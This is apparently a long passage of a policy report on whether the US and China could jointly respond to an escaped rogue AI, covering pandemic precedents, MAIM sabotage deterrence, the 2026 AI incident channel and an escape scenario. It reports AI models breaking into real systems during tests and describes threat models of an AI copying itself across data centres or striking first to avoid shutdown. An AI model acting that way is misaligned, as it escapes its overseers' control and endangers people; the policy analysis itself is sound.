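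Trump gave notice that month that the United States would leave the WHO. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, but Trump ordered it again in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States therefore no longer belongs to the organisation that helped the superpowers cooperate against smallpox.

The clearest case of rivalry harming public health took place in the Philippines. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, many posing as Filipinos. The campaign began in spring 2020, spread beyond Southeast Asia and ended in mid-2021. The military wanted to reduce China's influence and to retaliate for Chinese attempts to blame the United States for the pandemic.

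One target was the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac, the first available in the Philippines. It is unclear how many people refused it because of the campaign, since supplies were short and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scare over one for dengue fever. But the US military was trying to discredit a vaccine that could save lives in an allied country because a rival had made it.

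### Cooperation that continued

Scientists and companies often worked together while their governments were quarrelling. The American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of Holmes posting Zhang's sequence. In February 2020 American government scientists joined a WHO mission to China, although Beijing had not accepted earlier American offers to send a team. The same month, the American company Gilead supplied its antiviral remdesivir for trials in Wuhan.

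The American company Eli Lilly also agreed in May 2020 to develop an antibody discovered by Junshi Biosciences of Shanghai. US regulators authorised it in February 2021 for use with another antibody.

Scientists' cooperation on COVID-19 was similar to that between specialists in the smallpox campaign, but it depended on governments not interfering. Zhang could share a genome by letting a colleague publish it, but he could not have opened Wuhan's hospital records to foreign investigators. Companies could likewise exchange information about a rogue AI or help each other remove it from their machines, but they would need government help to make every data centre in a country comply.

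### How much of the harm came from rivalry?

Much of the early delay came from secrecy inside China. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for warning his colleagues about the disease. The city's health authority reported no new cases for almost two weeks in January, while local political meetings took place. These actions kept information from Chinese citizens and doctors as well as from Americans. Officials who feared punishment or embarrassment could have done the same even if China and the United States had been close allies.

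In a 2020 study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and officials could not have justified such measures before they understood the disease. But the figures suggest that secrecy in the first weeks may have done more damage than the diplomatic quarrel that began in March.

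Many American failures also had little to do with China. The CDC sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, which delayed testing for weeks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response at the request of the WHO's members, called February a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. By then they had the virus's genome, and the WHO had declared an international emergency.

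It is harder to say whether rivalry caused the reduction in American staff. The two governments were in a trade dispute when the embedded epidemiologist left, but the CDC said the post ended because China's technical ability had grown. More Americans in Beijing might have heard rumours sooner, but they could not have passed on facts that officials in Wuhan were keeping from the capital.

Rivalry more clearly caused the campaign in the Philippines and part of the fight over the WHO. It also made it easy for each government to excuse its own mistakes by blaming the other, which probably made later investigation harder. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident, and in 2025 the WHO's advisers said China had not provided some of the data they needed. Beijing would have had reasons to withhold embarrassing data anyway, but American accusations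 made openness riskier for Beijing.

Better relations between the US and China might keep either government from campaigning to discredit the other's remedy for a rogue AI, but would do less to make a frightened company or local official report an escape. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about its agents shows that concealment or slow reporting can happen between friendly countries too.

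### Which would a rogue AI resemble more?

A rogue AI would resemble COVID-19 more than smallpox in most of the ways that affect cooperation. With smallpox, the superpowers had nine years between the Soviet proposal and the intensified programme, and another ten to find the last case. During COVID-19, delays of a week or two mattered, and a rogue AI might leave governments even less time. Presidents would have to make expensive decisions at once, in full view of the public and the press, instead of leaving specialists to handle the response quietly over several years.

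Blame would also be a bigger problem than it was with smallpox. Smallpox was thousands of years old, so nobody could accuse Washington or Moscow of creating it. A rogue AI would have come from a particular laboratory, and the country responsible would have reason to hide the escape or dispute where it began. A government that admitted losing control of an AI might face demands for compensation or for limits on its AI industry, and its rival could use the admission to win over other countries.

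The remedy for a rogue AI would in some respects be more like the one for smallpox than the one for COVID-19. People already know how to disconnect machines and delete model weights. As with smallpox, the aim would have to be eradication, because one surviving copy could start the problem again. But an AI could hide, so it would be harder to find than a disease with a visible rash, and governments have no equivalent of a vaccine to give every data centre in advance. During COVID-19, a country could protect many of its own people with vaccines and border controls even if other countries did badly. Such partial success would be worth less against an AI that kept spreading from abroad.

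Relative gains would matter more in a response to a rogue AI than they did with smallpox or COVID-19. Donating smallpox vaccine did not weaken the Soviet Union, and both it and the United States saved money when the disease disappeared. The United States and China competed more over COVID-19, since each government wanted to show that it had handled the pandemic better, and vaccines became a way to gain influence. A response to a rogue AI could require one country to switch off the computers that its economic and military lead depended on.

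The comparison with COVID-19 may be too pessimistic in one respect. The disease killed a small enough share of those infected that leaders could downplay the danger or try to use it for political gain. They would find it harder to do either with an AI they knew could overthrow them.

Neither virus could negotiate or choose sides, so smallpox and COVID-19 are weak evidence about whether a government would accept a rogue AI's help. But the pandemic shows that cooperation can break down even when the threat offers neither side help. In 2020, Chinese officials and the US military spread false or unproven accusations against each other. A rogue AI could worsen such a dispute by helping one side discredit the other's method of finding the AI's copies.

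## Whether threats of sabotage between rivals would restrain dangerous AI

In most of the cases so far, rivalry has hindered joint action. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that it could also restrain dangerous AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect each great power to sabotage any rival project that comes close to AI dominance. If they are right, fear of sabotage could stop a reckless project even if the two governments never trusted each other.

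### How mutual sabotage would work

A superintelligence built in one state could ruin another in two ways. If its developers control it, they may use it to invent weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps including nuclear powers. If they lose control, the AI endangers every country, including those that had no part in building it. Beijing would therefore have reason to stop an American project whether it expected the project to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for the resulting deterrence, in which each power holds back because it expects the others to sabotage its project.

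A government that was worried about a rival's project could go through several steps:

1. It spies on the project to learn how capable the AI is and what the developers plan to do next.
2. It warns the rival government that it will not tolerate certain work.
3. It secretly degrades the project, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse.
4. It attacks the data centres or their power supply openly with cyberweapons.
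5. As a last resort, it destroys them with missiles or bombs.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) focuses on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design the next generation of AIs without human researchers. The paper describes this as the most plausible route to AI dominance and also a plausible way to lose control, since people would supervise so little of the work. A Chinese threat of sabotage motivated only by fear of American dominance could therefore also discourage the research most likely to produce a rogue AI.

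Hendrycks and Khoja think that states could carry out threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects today. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. As precedents for sabotage, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mention Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But neither target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could.

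### What would keep the situation stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments discuss which AI activities would provoke sabotage and agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small violation does not bring a large attack. Each side would avoid hardening its AI projects against sabotage and would let the other verify what it was doing, for example through chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

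Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would hurry to build such verification without a strong reason, and they think mutual threats of sabotage would provide one. This challenges the premise that rivalry keeps the United States and China from preparing together, because fear of each other's projects might persuade them to open their data centres to inspection.

Barnett and Scher think stability depends on how well each state can see the other's projects, how well it can sabotage them, and how long a secret breakout would take. Suppose China needs two months to notice a forbidden American project and another month to disrupt it. It could then stop a project that takes six months but not one that takes two. The countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. However, an AI that can do AI research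 might make a breakout quick even with few chips. The countries might then have to delete their best models, and it would be hard to prove that no copy remained.

The right level of security is also hard to find. Barnett and Scher want projects to be safe from terrorists but open enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage. Weak security might make it easier for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of the laboratory.

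### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is considering sabotage. He gives each claim a probability, assuming that any claims before it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
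|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AIs do the research | Dozens of Chinese nuclear warheads might survive an attack |
| China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its independence | The United States might retaliate fiercely |
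| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders might think that China is bluffing |

Delaney multiplies the three to get a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. Even on his own numbers, the chance of a delay may be higher. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the first two alone give 42%. And if the United States held back because it feared sabotage, no attack would be needed, so the second claim would be false even though MAIM had worked. Delaney recognises that the United States might decide not to race for this reason. But if attacks on data centres only delayed the race, the result would be far from the stable restraint that Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

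All of this requires China to take superintelligence seriously. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Such scepticism would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also remove much of the restraint that MAIM is supposed to provide.

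A government that fears its rival's dominance more than a rogue AI might also make matters worse. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on an early critique suggested that stealing a rival's model weights could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might relieve China's fear of American dominance, but a misaligned AI could then escape from either country. Barnett and Scher add that even if the two governments could promise not to dominate each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Under MAIM, rivals have the most reason to stop a project that seems about to win, so a careless project a year behind the leaders would attract less attention, even though its AI might also escape.

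### Would a rival notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that spies might find a data centre and still be unable to judge how dangerous its AI is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The second point is fair, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would work. A government that cannot tell which projects are dangerous will miss some of them and may attack harmless ones.

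A rival might also notice too late to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could choose earlier red lines if necessary.

Even a slow recursion might not have an obvious beginning. Wildeford and Delaney expect the United States to advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious on the day it happens, whereas a laboratory where AIs do all of the research might look much the same from outside as one where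 they do 95% of it.

Wildeford and Delaney also warn that developers might spread their work across many smaller data centres or move it underground. The reader who defended MAIM replied that states could agree to keep their chips concentrated to preserve their ability to stop each other. Such an agreement would need some of the trust that threats were supposed to replace. It also might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and bombing a few large data centres would then achieve little.

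### Would the threats lead to war?

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the US government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials expected this, they would not take Chinese threats of sabotage seriously.

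The milder forms of sabotage may also stop working. Barnett and Scher worry that each method of attack would work only once, because the victim would then fix the weakness it exploited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

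Hendrycks and Khoja argue that escalating gradually would let states signal rising alarm and leave time for negotiation. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. This may be a reasonable moral view, but it will not prevent a war unless the state under attack shares it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may add little reason to stop, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. They add that if it refused all talks, its rivals would learn what it intended. That is true, but a rival that learned this might decide to go to war.

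Some RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience might make a war over AI less likely, but backup power and duplicate data centres could also keep a rogue AI running unless their owners had a shutdown method that the AI could not disable.

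Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that nuclear powers would attack each other's AI projects. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it became clear that a rival's AIs were improving explosively. Threats would therefore be most believable shortly before it was too late to carry them out.

### Why racing could be self-defeating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an argument for restraint that does not rely on sabotage. It examines the case for an American project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. This case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions and shows that they also make a race extremely dangerous.

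If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear power, China has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. China might refrain if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. It might also refrain if it did not know how far the project had got, though such a large project would be hard to keep secret. If it refrained because it expected to win the race itself, the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

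Spying does not resolve the problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. Without that access, China has more reason to use force.

If an AI could give one state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because it could defeat any country's armed forces. The AI would have to improve very quickly to provide such a lead, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Methods of control that worked on earlier models might then fail, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman add that even an AI under firm control would give a small group in Washington enough power to stage a coup.

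The argument is strongest against people who want a race because they expect the winner to dominate the world. It is weaker against a government that wants better AI for its economy and reaches superintelligence one product at a time.

### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each rival gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

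With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will do the same. This supports the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the state values being left behind at −20, because the rival could then dominate it, it needs to be more than 72% sure. If it also thinks it could safely win a race alone, and values this at 9 instead of 2, it needs to be about 95% sure.

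Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that the United States would need high confidence in Chinese restraint before holding back. In it, American leaders expect a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would prefer to hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would not build it. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup, which would make restraint more attractive.

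*The Manhattan Trap* gives good reasons for both states to want mutual restraint, but they might not achieve it if each distrusted verification. Racing is also a stable outcome, because neither state would gain by stopping alone, just as neither would gain by refusing a rogue AI's offer that the other had accepted. RAND describes a study which found that the race could be even worse, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side is better off racing whatever the other does.

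Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because satellites can see very large data centres, and whistleblowers, auditors and devices on chips could provide further evidence. Inspectors would learn fewer military secrets if states kept the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military AI. Distributed training or more efficient algorithms would make verification harder, as Katzke and Futerman concede, and would also weaken MAIM.

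The ability to sabotage a rival could make restraint easier, because a state that discovered cheating would still have a way to stop it. If this raises the value of being left behind from −20 to −2 in the example, and the other numbers stay the same, the required confidence falls from 72% to 27%. Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest that fear of war may be enough to enforce an agreement. But sabotage only helps if the honest state discovers the cheating early enough, so verification would still matter.

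### Threats after an AI has escaped

Deterrence theory usually assumes that a government can stop whatever its rivals object to. That assumption would fail if an American AI had already escaped and was running in data centres in several countries. The threat of Chinese sabotage may have made American developers more careful beforehand, but the US government could no longer obey a demand to stop the AI, because it could only switch off the machines it knew about and could reach.

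The threat of sabotage would do little to deter a rogue AI, because the AI could survive the loss of one data centre through its copies elsewhere. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, it could copy the 80 terabytes of weights in Shulman's example in about 18 hours, and a government might need longer than that to decide on a strike.

Threats might still make the US government shut down its own data centres faster, but they might also make it hide the escape. If officials expected China to bomb any data centre where the AI was running, they would have good reason not to tell China where it was. They might spend several days trying to contain the AI alone while it kept spreading.

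A threat could also make the AI act sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them and the AI expects people to shut it down. Both may then have reason to strike first, even if they would prefer to cooperate. An AI that learned of a planned attack on its data centre could send out more copies of itself or try to disable the attackers' communications.

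### When a strike on another country's computers might help

A strike could be useful even though the threat of one does not deter the AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wanted its members to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", meaning one that people were using to violate the moratorium. An escaped AI would be a harder target because it could move.

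The case for a strike would be strongest in the first hours, if the AI was still in one or two known places and the host government could not or would not act. For example, the AI might have locked the operators out, or the government might have accepted its help. If each strike had a 90% chance of destroying the copy at its target, the chance of destroying every copy would be 81% with two copies, 35% with 10, and 4% with 30. This assumes that the attackers know where every copy is.

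A strike that missed some copies might still slow the AI down. If the remaining copies had to run on small, scattered machines, the AI might do less research and coordinate its attacks less well. The attackers could also try cutting the data centre's power and network connections before using missiles. But the host government could do this more quickly and safely, so it would make sense to ask it first.

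Which country hosts the AI also matters. If the AI were running in a small country whose government refused to act, the United States and China could agree on a strike as part of a joint response. A strike by one of them on the other would be far more dangerous.

### How a strike could prevent a joint response

Suppose American officials are convinced that a rogue AI is running in a large Chinese data centre. The Chinese government denies it, and the United States destroys the site. To Beijing, this would be an attack by the country that gains most from China's loss of computing power. If the United States had spent years threatening to sabotage Chinese AI, its claim about a rogue AI would sound like an excuse.

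The strike might also have destroyed the best evidence, leaving the United States with only its own intelligence reports. Investigators from both countries might otherwise have found the AI's weights on the machines or watched what it was doing. The United States could also have attacked the wrong data centre, especially if the AI had planted false evidence.

Delaney warns that because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, a government may see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended. If China retaliated against American data centres, each country would start treating its remaining computers as military assets and would not want to switch them off at the other's request. The two countries would probably also stop sharing intelligence about the AI, in case it helped the other side choose targets.

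A war between the United States and China would help a rogue AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that armed conflict could make loss of control harder to detect and contain, partly because outsiders lack reliable information about what happens inside conflict zones. The paper covers wars other than those between great powers, but American investigators would have even less access to Chinese data centres if the two countries were at war.

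China might also become more willing to accept the AI's help. A government that had refused the AI before the strike might reconsider once it had lost its best computers and was at war with the country that destroyed them.

The two governments could reduce the need for such strikes by arranging in advance how to shut down their own data centres. Barnett and Scher ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". One possibility is cut-off switches that the other country's inspectors had tested but only the host could operate. The United States could then ask China to use a switch and could check for itself that the machines had stopped. The switches would work only for data centres that both governments knew about. If China expected American strikes, it would have good reason to build some data centres in secret, and a rogue AI that reached one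 of them would be very hard for anyone outside China to find.

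## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and an incident channel for warnings. This is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors test cut-off switches, which would take far more trust than they have shown so far. But the agreement is the most direct evidence on whether the two governments will prepare together for an AI emergency.

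### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no substantive agreement in what either side published. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. In August 2024 they agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, but it did not take place.

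When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had wanted to give that decision to a computer, so neither gave up anything by agreeing, and they arranged no way to verify the promise.

Official talks on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

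During the summer, American companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into real computer systems. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four such incidents, which had occurred during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

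OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. They fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead.

Anthropic's models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, which is very different from copying themselves abroad to avoid a shutdown. But the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that rivals could easily misread cyber incidents involving AI as intentional escalation.

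In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

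On 24 September, Trump gave little sign that he was about to sign an agreement. He posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel late the following night.

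### The American and Chinese texts

The two governments published separate descriptions of what they had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
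|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Two months later, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reported that Trump proposed cooperation on super intelligence and Xi proposed cooperation on the risks of AI.

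Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so both texts probably describe the same channel. But a Chinese official reading an urgent message could take "SI incident" to mean one involving an AI far more intelligent than people, when the escaped model might be much weaker. The Chinese word *anquan* creates a similar problem because it means both safety and security. A shared glossary would fix both problems with little effort if officials wrote it before they needed it.

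The Chinese text lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items. It also says the two militaries still have to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The incident channel is therefore separate from the military lines, and an AI incident that looked like an attack might require both.

Both descriptions leave out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

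### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the next exchange to share methods of testing AI models and to set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented the dialogue as a way to avoid misunderstandings while the countries went on competing.

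Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in all major military operations, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

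Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place separately or whether the presidents' conversation was meant to count as it. The two governments may also have made progress in private, since they would have good reasons not to publish details of an emergency line.

The military understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it, though Xi said that AI should always stay under human control.

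The understanding covers how much power governments give their own AIs. If they kept to it, a rogue AI would find it harder to start a war by feeding false warnings to an automated weapon system. The understanding would not help governments find or stop a rogue AI, so they would need the incident channel for that.

### A model escapes to China

Suppose engineers at an American company discover at 6 p.m. on a Friday, Washington time, that a copy of their most advanced model is on rented servers in China. It is 7 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The times below are invented and fairly optimistic.

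| Hours after discovery | What happens | What the governments have not publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineers cannot tell whether a thief moved the model or the model moved itself | Whether an unexplained transfer counts as an incident |
| 3 | Executives and lawyers discuss whether to call the government | Whether companies must report, to whom and how quickly |
| 6 | Several departments in Washington argue about telling Beijing | Who can authorise a warning |
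| 8 | The warning goes out on Saturday afternoon, Beijing time | Who answers at a weekend, and how they know the message is genuine |
| 10 | Chinese officials ask where the model is and how to recognise it | What the sender must share and what it may withhold |
| 14 | Police reach the data centre, which also runs a hospital's records | Whether the recipient has to act, and who pays for the damage |
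| 20 | Beijing reports that the servers are off | Whether Americans may check, and what happens to the weights |
| 30 | Another copy appears in a third country | Who contacts its government, and whether they do so together |

The first delay could occur even without any friction with China, because a company will usually know about an incident before any government does, and the published texts place no duty on companies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law's definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so an escape that hurt no one might not count unless the model had also deceived its developer. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government about its agents.

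The hardest problem may be what Washington has to reveal at hour 10. If it tells Beijing which servers hold the model, it also reveals where to find the weights of one of America's most valuable AIs. Chinese officials could switch off the servers as requested but keep the disks holding the weights.

American officials might therefore try to deal with the escape in secret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they rate the AI spreading out of control as a loss of 100 and China copying the model as a loss of 20. If they warn Beijing, there is a 10% chance that the AI spreads anyway and a 60% chance that China copies it, for an expected loss of 22. If they say nothing, China learns nothing and the only risk is that the AI spreads, so silence has the lower expected loss as long as they put that risk below 22%. Officials who were 80% confident that they could contain the AI alone would stay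 silent.

Suppose inspectors could watch the Chinese operators destroy the disks, and this reduced the chance of copying to 10%. The expected loss from a warning would fall to 12, and officials would need to be more than 88% confident before they preferred silence. A way to verify deletion could therefore lead to earlier warnings, even though inspectors would use it only at the end of the process.

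Chinese officials would have their own reasons to doubt an American warning. An American intelligence agency that had hacked a Chinese data centre could use the channel to blame a runaway AI, and the incidents of 2026 have made that excuse more believable. The officials might also suspect a trick to make them shut down useful computers, although Washington would be less likely to invent a story that made it look careless.

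The harm from a slow answer would depend partly on how many machines the AI could get. If it copied itself every two hours and every copy did the same, one copy could become 64 in 12 hours. But 64 copies of Shulman's 80-terabyte model would need at least 32,000 of the larger chips in his example, and nearly all operators would notice if a stranger took over that many. The AI would probably run out of machines before it reached 64 copies. An alert to the large Chinese cloud companies might therefore be more useful in the first hours than an alert to a ministry, if the companies had permission to act on it.

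Bessent has spoken of each side warning the other about its own models. That may leave out an AI of unknown origin, which would cause the most suspicion. It also fits open models badly. Anyone can download and run an open Chinese model, so it cannot escape in the usual sense, and it is unclear whether Beijing would have to report an agent that someone in Brazil built with it. The Soviet–American agreement of 1971 avoided part of this problem by requiring notice of unexplained events as well as known accidents.

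The channel has no published means of verification or enforcement. If Beijing falsely reported that it had deleted a model, Washington could complain or stop sending warnings, but stopping would also hurt Washington.

### Who answered in 2001 and 2023

The United States and China have had crisis lines since the 1990s, but the lines have often failed when the Americans most wanted an answer.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3, with 24 people on board, made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island. In 1998, the two countries had set up a telephone link between their presidents and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers met to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

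The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many senior Chinese officers, but they did not return his calls. He had to wait until that evening for a meeting at the foreign ministry. American diplomats first saw the crew two days after the collision. China released the crew after 11 days, after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without permission.

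The EP-3 is a close precedent for an AI model on foreign servers, because it was an American aircraft with secret equipment that ended up in China by accident. The crew tried to destroy their equipment and data before Chinese soldiers boarded. China kept the aircraft for three months, during which it could study it, and sent it home in pieces. American officials who found their model in a Chinese data centre would expect China to study the model too.

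In February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one. Communication between diplomats had gone better. The Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret the day before the balloon was shot down, though it said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the senior diplomat Wang Yi spoke to Secretary of State Antony Blinken by telephone.

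Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. But Chinese officers have sometimes answered. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to General Li Zuocheng in October 2020 and January 2021 because American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack, and he wanted to reassure Li that none was coming.

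In 2001 and 2023 the United States was demanding something, or had just used force, and Chinese leaders had not yet settled on their account of what had happened. Milley offered reassurance and asked for nothing. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that Beijing may be readier to answer a warning about an escaped American model, for which nobody could blame China, than questions about an escaped Chinese one. Beijing might be less ready to answer if the warning also asked China to switch off its own data centres, because the United States would then be making a demand as well as apologising.

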